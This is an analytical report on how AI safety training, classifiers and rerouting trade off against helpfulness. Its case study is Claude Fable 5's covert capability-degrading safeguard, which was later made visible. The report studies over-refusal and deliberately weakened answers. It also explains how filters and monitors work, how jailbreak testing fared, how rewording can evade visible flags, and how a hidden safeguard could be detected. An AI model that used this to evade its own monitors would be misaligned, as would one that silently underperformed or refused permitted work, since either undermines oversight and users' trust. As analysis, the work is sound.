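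Needless hedging is harder to count than refusals. In an early example, someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the hedging came from their instructions, which had told contractors to reward humility. A test that counts refusals would not have caught this answer, because the model did not refuse.

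### Training on the answer instead of the refusal

Until GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models to judge a request and then either comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that this approach can make a model too permissive or too strict. It compares two prompts that ask for the same technical figures for igniting fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model gave all the figures when the wording was more technical, but refused outright when it sounded slightly more suspicious.

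With "safe completions", training looks at the answer instead. The model learns to choose between answering in full, giving general guidance without the dangerous details, and declining with a reason and some alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each answer earns

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. Suppose somebody asks about the circuit for a firework display. In an invented example, full instructions might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.09. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. An overview of the safety rules, with advice to get the figures from the manufacturer, might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Because the scores multiply, extra helpfulness can't make up for a seriously unsafe answer, and a safe but useless one earns little.

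In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two copies of a model similar to o4-mini, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. Both copies received the same amount of safety training and the same other data. The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. The tests used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each.

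In the controlled pair, safe completions made the model safer on "dual-use" prompts, which could serve a good or a bad purpose. Safety stayed about the same on clearly harmless or malicious prompts, though it fell slightly on malicious requests for help with crime. On a scale of 1 to 4, helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones.

That last, odd-sounding gain comes largely from the scale, on which a flat refusal automatically scores 1, general safety advice 2, and a useful alternative 3. A model that learns to add a helpline or a legal option to its refusals will gain a point without helping anyone do what they asked. The small gain on harmless prompts matters more to most users.

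People who had not seen OpenAI's safety policy also rated 2,000 pairs of answers about crime and similar subjects. They judged 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87 per cent of the refusing model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of pairs and the refusing model's in 30 per cent, with the rest tied. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the two models were equally safe, and safe-completion training added about half a point of helpfulness. Graders rated the potential harm of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to these prompts as moderate or high 14.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.7 per cent for o3's.

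These are good results, and the controlled comparison makes it hard to attribute them to anything but the training method. OpenAI's own models graded most of the tests using OpenAI's policy, but the human ratings agree with their grades. Other researchers have taken up the idea. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the decision to refuse but adjusts the model's internal signals as it writes, so that the refusal includes an explanation and constructive alternatives.

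Safe completions also change what over-refusal looks like. A criminologist who once got a refusal may now get a polite overview that omits the important part. OpenAI's October 2026 rule on past attacks calls for much the same kind of answer. A test that counts refusals would record an improvement in both cases. To detect the loss of usefulness, a tester would have to check whether the criminologist could use the answer.

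### Whether the trade-off is inherent

The best argument that safety must reduce helpfulness starts from dual-use requests. If 1,000 people send a chatbot the same question about a toxin and ten of them intend harm, the chatbot can either answer in full and help those ten or refuse and fail the other 990. A more intelligent model would face the same problem, because the question doesn't show who intends harm. A partial answer still gives the ten some help and gives the others less than a full answer would.

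Experiments also support this view. Bai and colleagues trained some reward models only on helpfulness and others only on harmlessness, and each kind did much worse than chance at judging the other quality. The 2025 survey on trustworthiness in reasoning includes the loss in its definition, saying that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" sacrifice general performance. It adds that a slight loss remained even after the best remedies it had found. Saachi Jain, the OpenAI safety head, said in 2026 that anything to do with safety involves a trade-off. She also co-wrote the safe-completions paper, so she knew about the progress.

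Those who blame crude training can point out that the largest losses came from the crudest methods. Huang and colleagues trained a model for ten minutes on identical refusals, with no harmless requests, mathematics or other material to preserve its other skills, so a loss was unsurprising. Each time researchers added what was missing, the loss shrank, and Xie and colleagues' add-on version eliminated it. A model that reasons well should also be better at distinguishing a chemist's request from a poisoner's when the conversation contains clues. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models were better at judging helpfulness and harmlessness at once.

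The forum essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that AI companies adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback because it made their models perform better, and would have had to do so even if they cared nothing for safety. This is true of the method as a whole, but the method trains models to follow instructions as well as to avoid harm, and the instruction training could easily account for the commercial benefit. The essay's argument would be stronger if it compared models trained only to be helpful with models trained to be harmless too.

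The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of loss. The experiments support the second view for abilities unrelated to danger, such as algebra. Rewording the examples cut Xie and colleagues' losses from 39 points to nine and from 21 to eight, while their add-on version and Sun and colleagues' models lost little or nothing overall. *EvalSafetyGap* similarly advises researchers to measure safety and usefulness together and not to assume that improving one must reduce the other. The first view is stronger for requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. The comparison of STAR-1 with R1-ACT shows that better training can remove pointless refusals, but some users with good reasons will still get less than they asked for unless the chatbot can find out who they are.

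### From open models to commercial updates

Most of these experiments used models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, which are probably far smaller than the leading commercial ones. If Bai and colleagues are right that small models forget more easily, the losses in the tables are larger than a chatbot such as ChatGPT would suffer. The training was also much simpler than a commercial provider's. OpenAI has known since 2022 that it should mix old training material in with the new, and it tests models before launch, so it would probably notice if one had lost a third of its mathematical ability.

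A loss of a point or two would be much easier to miss or accept. The October 2025 update that made GPT-5 Instant safer for people in distress came with a two-point drop in factual accuracy, and Sun and colleagues' largest model lost a little over one point of general knowledge. Neither figure proves that commercial safety updates reduce performance by this much, since OpenAI may have changed other things and the second figure comes from one test of one model. But both are more plausible guides to the size of the loss than the 31 points in *Safety Tax*.

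The open-model experiments are more useful for predicting which updates are risky. A provider rushing to block a newly discovered misuse might fine-tune its chatbot on a small batch of refusals, with few harmless examples and little time for testing. Huang and colleagues did something similar, and ten examples were enough to cause over-refusal, so that would probably be the first symptom.

Providers could measure the size of the alignment tax in their own models. OpenAI came close with the two copies of a model it compared for the safe-completions paper, but both had safety training, so the comparison shows which kind is better, not how much safety training reduces performance. Testing a third copy without safety training alongside the other two on mathematics, programming and factual questions would measure the tax directly in a commercial model.

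## The cost of filters and rerouting

Classifiers don't change the model's weights, so their drawbacks differ from those of safety training. They block some harmless requests, take time to run and use computing power, which costs money. If the system has a fallback, some users get a weaker model's answer.

### How input and output classifiers work

An input classifier checks the user's message before the main model answers it, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. Each scores how likely the text is to be harmful, and the system acts when the score passes a threshold the provider has chosen. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more harmless requests.

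*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built both kinds of filter. The researchers started with a "constitution", which lists in plain English what the chatbot may and may not discuss. In chemistry, the permitted list includes the properties of household chemicals, and the forbidden list includes purifying restricted ones. A language model without safety training wrote example questions and answers for both lists, and the researchers made more by translating and paraphrasing these. They then trained classifiers to tell permitted examples from forbidden ones. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain only the classifiers. Without the permitted list, the classifiers would block far too much.

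The output classifier's task is harder because chatbots show their answers one token (a word or part of one) at a time, so it has to judge an answer before it is complete. At every token, Anthropic's classifier predicts whether the whole answer will turn out to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the prediction passes a threshold. A long, harmless answer therefore gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake. A hypothetical classifier that made 1,000 independent checks on each answer, each with a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, would cut off about 1 per cent of harmless answers. Checks on neighbouring words aren't independent, but Anthropic's later system does average its scores over several tokens so that one odd word can't end an answer.

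Filters can also delay answers. Sharma and colleagues required that users still see the first words of an answer quickly, which is one reason the output classifier checks the answer while the model is still writing it.

### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

The first version of the classifier system refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it unusable as a product. An improved version, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 1.74 per cent. A third version covered only chemical weapons. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. The system blocked more than 95 per cent of a set of hostile test prompts, compared with 14 per cent without the classifiers.

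The paper is best known for reporting that people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break the system and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on nearly every forbidden question in a subject. But they were attacking the version that refused 44 per cent of traffic. The chemical weapons version faced only automated tests, so Sharma and colleagues did not show that a single system was both that hard to break and that cheap to run.

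Before measuring the protection, the researchers also set limits on false positives. One limit allowed at most half a percentage point of extra false positives on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They then picked the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. The low refusal rate is therefore partly a design decision, and another provider could choose different limits with the same classifiers.

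A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that they had greatly reduced the computing needed. Their first change, replacing the two separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", increased it by 50 per cent. The exchange classifier reads the answer together with the question, because the same words can be harmless after one question and dangerous after another.

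A two-stage design offset the extra computing. A lightweight classifier screened all traffic and passed anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. A false alarm in the first stage used a little more computing but did not deny the user an answer, so the first stage could be set to flag traffic readily. About 10 per cent of traffic reached the second stage.

The largest saving came from replacing the first classifier with a linear probe. As the main model processes text, it produces long lists of internal numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

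score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the *h* values are the model's internal numbers, the *w* values are the weights and *b* is a constant. Producing the *h* values takes a lot of computation, but the main model has already done it. For Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

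The table compares their four systems. A serious breach is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious breaches per 100,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
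| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 in the last row is a percentage of the compute used by the older classifiers, not of the chatbot's. If the older classifiers added roughly the 23.7 per cent that Sharma and colleagues reported, the new system adds less than 1 per cent to the compute needed to run the chatbot.

The refusal rate of 0.05 per cent comes from a month-long shadow deployment that began in December 2025, in which the classifiers scored real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without changing the answers. The rate is about a third lower than the 0.073 per cent listed for the older type of classifier in Cunningham and colleagues' table, and slightly higher than the rate for the two-stage system that preceded the final one. These comparisons are fairer than the one Cunningham and colleagues make with the 0.38 per cent from 2025, which suggests a drop of almost 90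 per cent.

The safety gain is less certain than the saving. Attackers found 13 serious breaches of the older system in 695,000 attempts and one breach of the final system in 198,000. Chance alone could fairly easily produce a difference of that size.

In both papers, the mistakes also seem to fall mostly on certain users. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A chemist could therefore have a much worse experience than the overall refusal rate suggests.

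### Why most flags can be wrong

When malicious requests are rare, a classifier can judge almost all requests correctly and still flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its classifier flags 95 per cent of the malicious requests and 0.4 per cent of the rest. It would flag 95 malicious requests and about 4,000 harmless ones, so about 98 per cent of the flagged requests would be harmless.

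| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious requests | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless requests | about 4,000 | about 995,900 |

About 4,000 of the 4,095 flags, or 98 per cent, are mistakes because malicious requests have a low base rate, meaning they are rare. If 10,000 of the million requests were malicious, the same classifier would flag 9,500 of them and about 3,960 harmless ones, so only 29 per cent of its flags would be wrong. Even with a false positive rate of 0.05 per cent, if 100 requests were malicious, the classifier would flag 500 harmless ones, and 84 per cent of its flags would still be wrong.

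The classifier can still be useful, depending on what it blocks. Denying 4,000 people one answer each might be justified if it blocks 95 requests about nerve agents, but not if it blocks 95 requests for rude limericks. However, so many mistaken flags are a good reason not to suspend an account over a single one.

A false positive rate of 0.4 per cent means that the chatbot wrongly flags one harmless request in 250, which most people would barely notice if the mistakes were spread evenly. But if 20,000 of a million harmless requests were about chemistry, and all 4,000 mistaken flags fell on those, the chatbot would flag a fifth of the harmless chemistry requests.

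### Scores with a fallback

When a system reroutes flagged requests instead of refusing them, users lose only the difference between the two models. With no refusals, the earlier formula for a test score simplifies to

S = (1 − f) × main + f × fallback

where *f* is the share of requests flagged, and *main* and *fallback* are the two models' average scores. If the main model scores 80 and the fallback 60, S is 79 when the system flags 5 per cent of requests and 68 when it flags 60 per cent.

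This estimate still assumes that flagged questions are no harder than the rest, which is often doubtful. Providers tend to filter requests on subjects in which a new model has become dangerously good, and the older fallback may be furthest behind in those same subjects. Without the assumption, the loss is *f* multiplied by the gap between the two models on the flagged questions alone. If the main model would score 80 on those questions and the fallback only 30, flagging 5 per cent of requests lowers the overall score by 2.5 points instead of one.

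An average can also hide a much larger loss for some users. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 80 of them about biology, and the classifier flags 48 of the biology questions and two of the others. It has flagged 5 per cent of the test, so with the original scores of 80 and 60 the chatbot gets 79 overall. But it has flagged 60 per cent of the biology questions, so the chatbot gets 68 on those. The provider can accurately report a loss of one point even though biologists see a loss of 12. The same arithmetic applies to security work, and a test with no security questions would show no loss at all.

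Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with its fallback switched on, which lets safeguards send flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The announcement gives no scoring formula, but the company apparently marked whichever model's answer came back, so the published scores would reflect both models. Opus took over in about 8 per cent of tasks, mostly science questions. The rate was 9 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but only 2 per cent on the company's test of office work.

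With the fallback, Fable 5 scored 53 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, just over seven points more than Opus 4.8. If the flagged questions were of average difficulty, the formula gives Fable 5 a score of about 53.7 without the fallback, so the fallback lowered its score by less than a point. Outsiders can't easily check that assumption, because Anthropic did not release the version with fewer safeguards to the public.

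According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, some testers wanted a "pure" score for Fable 5 alone, and others wanted a "practical" score that included refusals and fallbacks. Through the API, a flagged request got no answer unless the tester had turned on the fallback, and the tester could count a missing answer as a failure. Setting the fallback score to zero in the formula gives about 49 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, so the scoring rule alone can move the result by four points.

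Even the flag rates are hard to compare. Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4 per cent of the output tokens for Fable 5.1, the updated version of September 2026. It is unclear whether this improves on the earlier figure of 8 per cent of tasks, because answers to flagged tasks vary in length.

### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI began rerouting some ChatGPT conversations in September 2025 to protect the user. On 2 September, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the person had chosen. OpenAI said it would do this because its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

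If the reasoning model handles distress better than the model the user picked, the gap in the formula is negative and rerouting raises the score. The user can still lose things the score doesn't measure, such as a familiar tone, a quick reply or the model they chose.

Users discovered the router before OpenAI confirmed that it was running. According to *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (lex-au), a post on X on 27 September reported that ChatGPT was sending people's messages to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day that OpenAI had started testing the system and that it switched models only temporarily, for single messages (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

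Turley also described a broader trigger for rerouting than OpenAI had in its post of 2 September. As The Decoder pointed out, OpenAI had presented the router as a safeguard for acute distress, whereas Turley spoke of "sensitive and emotional topics". Readers of the post knew that some rerouting was coming, but not that it might affect people who were merely sad. ChatGPT named the active model only to users who asked.

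Neither the post nor Turley's statement gave an error rate for the router. Evaluating it would require knowing both how often it misses distressed messages and how often it switches ordinary ones. The base-rate problem applies here too, because acute distress is rare in ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's before-and-after tests of GPT-5 that October did not cover the router.

Speed was one reason for the October switch to GPT-5 Instant, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). The switch applied when the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model that doesn't reason at length. The slower replies had evidently been a drawback, and a long pause is especially bad for someone in a crisis.

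### Suspected hacking and GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, with a router meant to prevent harm to other people. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes two tiers of monitoring. A fast classifier first checks whether the material is about cybersecurity. If it is, a second model reasons about whether the material is harmful or "high-risk dual use", a category for advanced techniques that both attackers and defenders need. OpenAI could then block the material, send some traffic to a less capable model, or count the flag against the account.

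OpenAI's first tier screens only for topic, whereas Anthropic's probe detects signs of harm. A developer patching their own server would therefore routinely trigger OpenAI's second check, so the error rate of that check matters most to them.

OpenAI published the monitor's recall, which is the share of dangerous material it catches, and its precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct.

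| Material checked | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three-quarters of the flagged responses were false alarms. OpenAI said it had accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous material, and that the monitor would sometimes block low-risk work. But these figures come from a deliberately difficult test of borderline cases and attacks that an earlier monitor had missed. Precision on real traffic could be higher, because most real requests are easier to judge, or lower, because dangerous ones are rarer.

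The precision figures also leave out some of the effect on legitimate users. A professional who looks for weaknesses in a client's network with the client's permission may need the techniques that OpenAI classes as high-risk dual use. If the monitor flags a request for help with them, the test counts the flag as correct, but the professional still loses access to the better model.

The monitor also failed to stop some attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak after about ten hours of manual testing. OpenAI, which also relied on other safeguards such as account restrictions, said the monitor needed further strengthening.

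Users got less detail than readers of the system card. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Cyber Safety* said that suspicious requests might go to GPT-5.2 and that this would affect "a very small portion of traffic", but gave no number. At the time, only a test version of OpenAI's command-line program displayed a notice about rerouting, and the company promised notices in its other programs within days.

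Some users noticed the rerouting themselves. In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a Pro subscriber reported that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different on 12 February. The user turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. A single report can't show how common this was, but a log entry identifying the model is much better evidence than an impression that the answers have got worse. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, another user complained that false cybersecurity flags were causing existing users to lose access to the model.

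A few people could also suffer large losses even though the affected share of traffic is small. When checks apply to whole accounts, a flagged programmer may get GPT-5.2 for everything, including work unrelated to security, so *f* is close to 100 per cent for that person even if it is small across all users. OpenAI said that affected users could regain access by verifying their identity, and that it planned to move from checking accounts to checking individual requests in most cases.

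The API rules later became harsher in one respect. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers the newer GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, says that suspicious activity can lead to an error message or a temporary loss of access instead of a weaker answer. If a company doesn't give each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend the whole company. A mistaken suspension can last seven days unless the company appeals successfully, and all its customers could lose the service because of one person's harmless requests.

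### Giving access back to professionals

A better classifier can't fully solve the problem of dual-use requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer fixing a program or from someone who wants to break into it. The scheme it announces collects information about the user instead. Individuals can verify their identity, companies can request access for a whole team, and researchers who need still more permissive models can apply to a separate, invitation-only programme.

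A provider could reasonably loosen the filter for verified security staff while keeping it strict for everyone else. Few criminals will hand over their identity documents to be verified, so suppose that these staff send a million requests and only one is malicious. The classifier from the base-rate example would then flag about 4,000 harmless requests to catch, at most, one harmful one.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI said that approved defenders would get fewer refusals from classifiers when they analyse malware, look for vulnerabilities or check that a fix works. They still may not steal data, deploy malware or test systems without permission, and OpenAI continues to monitor them. Identity is only a rough guide to intent, since someone with a genuine security job can also misuse the model.

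OpenAI has since divided access more finely. Under the API rules in *Cybersecurity checks*, Daybreak Blue approval applies only to a particular person or service, project, model and product. A higher level, Daybreak Red, needs separate approval. The same alias can also lead to different models depending on what OpenAI has approved, so two testers who type the same model name on the same day may get different results.

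To get verified, people have to share personal information and wait for approval, and OpenAI conceded that joining would not suit everyone. Biologists have had fewer options than security staff. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for its Opus models, but its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says only that the company plans to consider ways of opening its stronger Fable models to more biology and security research. Until it opens them, a biologist whose legitimate questions keep triggering the filter can report the mistakes, rewrite the questions or accept the weaker model's answers.

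## Claude Fable 5: a case of safeguards changed after release

Anthropic changed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 at least three times in the two months after its release and explained the changes publicly. It also offers the same model, with some safeguards removed, to a small group of approved partners as Claude Mythos 5. Unusually for a commercial model, published results therefore exist both with and without those safeguards.

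### The launch in June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. On 9 June it released Fable 5, the first model of that class for the general public, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead and the user got a notice.

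Anthropic said it had set the classifiers cautiously so that it could release the model quickly, and that they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The effect on users was very uneven, because most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8. Understanding AI reported in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch the day after the launch but got a normal answer a day later. In *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Claburn (2026) reported similar complaints from customers. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

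The filters seem to have been hard to bypass. Outside testers in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. One of Anthropic's testing partners sent Fable 5 single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. The safeguards also reduced privacy, because Anthropic began keeping all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. The company said the data would help it detect new attacks and reduce false positives.

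Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model itself very rarely over-refuses on subjects such as users' wellbeing and political bias. Much of the needless blocking therefore probably came from the classifiers, not the model's training. The card also reports some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, which Anthropic says it largely fixed by changing the system prompt on Claude.ai. That fix would not automatically reach people who use Claude through other companies' software.

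### One model with and without its filters

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so any difference between their scores must come from the safeguards around the model, the test conditions or chance, rather than from safety training that only one of them received. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its fallback switched on.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
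| SWE-bench Pro (harder software problems) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

The filters made almost no difference on the first three tests. On Terminal-Bench they lowered the score by 3.7 points, about 70 per cent of the new model's advantage over Opus 4.8. A classifier interrupted 20.9 per cent of the Terminal-Bench trials, and Opus 4.8 finished those tasks.

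That loss is larger than expected from the flag rate alone. If the flagged tasks had been of average difficulty, the fallback formula would give 0.791 × 88 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9 per cent, a loss of about one point. Opus 4.8 may have been especially weak on the flagged tasks, or it may have struggled to continue work that another model had started. Chance could also explain part of the difference, since 3.7 points is only about 16 of the 445 trials.

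A table of scores can also leave out the tasks that the filters affect most. Anthropic gave no Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, in which a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block that kind of work. Engineers sometimes have legitimate reasons to do this, such as replacing old software whose source code is lost. For that work, Fable 5 offered little or no improvement over Opus 4.8, even though its average scores were close to those of Mythos 5.

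### A safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic described a further safeguard on page 13 of the 319-page system card but did not mention it in the launch announcement. It covered requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building systems that train a model across many machines or designing specialised chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user.

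Anthropic has since replaced that passage, but Willison (2026) and thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, preserve the original wording. It named three methods as examples:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model reads, for instance by adding an instruction that the user didn't write.
- A steering vector is a list of numbers added to the model's internal signals while it works, which pushes its answers in a chosen direction.
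- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights, which a provider can switch on for some requests and leave off for others.

The original weights stayed the same, but any of these methods could make the model less capable while it worked on a flagged request. Anthropic's early prototypes did so severely, causing repeated reasoning failures, according to the system card. The company changed the safeguard before launch but did not publish a test of how much the launched version worsened answers.

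Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If exactly 0.1 per cent of organisations had sent all the affected traffic, and each had an average amount of traffic overall, the safeguard would have weakened about 30 per cent of the answers they received. AI developers probably send more requests than most customers, so the share of their answers affected may have been much lower, though probably still far above 0.03 per cent.

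Anthropic described the safeguard publicly at launch, so it was not a silent update, though users couldn't tell whether it had affected a particular answer. The system card disclosed the safeguard and said that no other model would take over. Some news reports described it inaccurately. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* said that Fable 5 secretly sent requests to a lesser model and that the documentation did not disclose this.

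### The objections

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, even if they frustrated people. He mainly objected that a model that became less intelligent without notice was itself misaligned, and that he could no longer trust it in his own field. He also asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, as it did for its other restricted subjects.

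Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the secrecy "shockingly hostile". He thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the restrictions would hold back people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

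These critics made two different objections. Lambert and Ball mostly objected to the secrecy, which Anthropic could fix by telling users when the safeguard had acted. Howard and Neyshabur objected to Anthropic deciding who could use its best model for which research, and a notice would not address that. Anthropic said the safeguard was narrow and should leave most AI research unaffected. Neyshabur's examples also involve biology, and Fable 5 was already openly sending biology requests to Opus 4.8.

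The secrecy could also mislead researchers. A tester who asked Fable 5 to design training infrastructure might have recorded deliberately weakened answers as the model's real ability. With a visible fallback, the tester can count the flagged questions and report them separately. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* concludes from the case that AI companies should give guarantees about how they run a finished model, not only about how they intend to train it. Otherwise, a company can train a model to be helpful and honest and then add something that makes it behave differently.

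Users also had no good way to confirm a suspected mistake. According to Futurism, the research firm SemiAnalysis said that Anthropic's filters were affecting its work on GPU inference (running trained models on specialised chips). This may have been a false positive, since Anthropic's examples of restricted work concerned building models and designing chips, but it is unclear from SemiAnalysis' post which safeguard was responsible.

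### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard

Anthropic restricted this work because it thought Fable 5 might help other developers build powerful AI without adequate safeguards. The company admitted it was uncertain how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it most wanted to slow down were also the most willing to break those terms.

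Anthropic's reason for hiding the safeguard was more technical. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target. Anthropic had therefore expected to release the model quickly with very few false positives.

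Telling users when a classifier has flagged their requests can lead the provider to flag more harmless ones. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and a forbidden request scores 0.9. If users never learn whether they have been flagged, the provider can set the threshold at 0.85. If a notice appears each time, someone can keep rewording the request to disguise it until the notice disappears, perhaps lowering its score to 0.7. To catch the disguised request, the provider has to lower the threshold to 0.7, which also flags every harmless request that scores between 0.7 and 0.85. The provider could instead train a better classifier that gives the disguised request a high score, but that takes longer.

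This advantage of secrecy is real but probably limited, because Anthropic had announced the safeguard in its system card and a rival laboratory knew to look for it. The rival could send the same engineering problem to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and notice if Fable 5 did no better, or reword the problem and see whether the answer improved. These tests are slower and less certain than watching for a notice, but a well-funded developer could run them more easily than a student whose harmless request had triggered the safeguard by mistake.

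Secrecy also makes false positives harder to find. Users can report an unwanted fallback if they see it, but if they only see a poor answer, they may assume that the model is bad at the task. Anthropic published no test supporting its claim of very few false positives. It could have measured them by having experts label a sample of flagged requests, without telling users which ones were flagged.

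### The switch to a visible fallback

Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It kept the restriction on requests for frontier AI development but promised that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8. In an update to his post, Lambert praised the quick correction but said it did not fully restore trust. Willison wrote that it would have been much better to drop this category of refusals altogether.

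According to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026), Anthropic said that keeping the visible safeguard robust would "unfortunately mean more false positives while we improve the classifiers". This is unusually direct evidence of a trade-off, because the provider predicted that its own correction would make the filter less precise. But Anthropic gave no figure for the predicted increase and no flag rate for this safeguard after the change.

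The harm from each mistake also changed. Before, a user with a harmless request might unknowingly get a weakened answer and build on it. Now more users might get an answer from Opus 4.8, but they would know why and could rewrite the question or use another provider's model. A user who relies on the answer might well prefer an occasional visible interruption to a smaller chance of a secretly weakened answer.

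On 11 June, Anthropic revised the system card and listed the change at the front. Fallback is automatic in Claude's apps but optional in the main API, so the same classifier decision can result in a slightly weaker answer in the app and a failed request in another company's software.

### Suspension and return

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did so after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

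During those 19 days, users lost far more access than the filters had ever blocked. But the direct cause was a government order, so this episode is weak evidence of how much users usually lose from a provider's safety updates.

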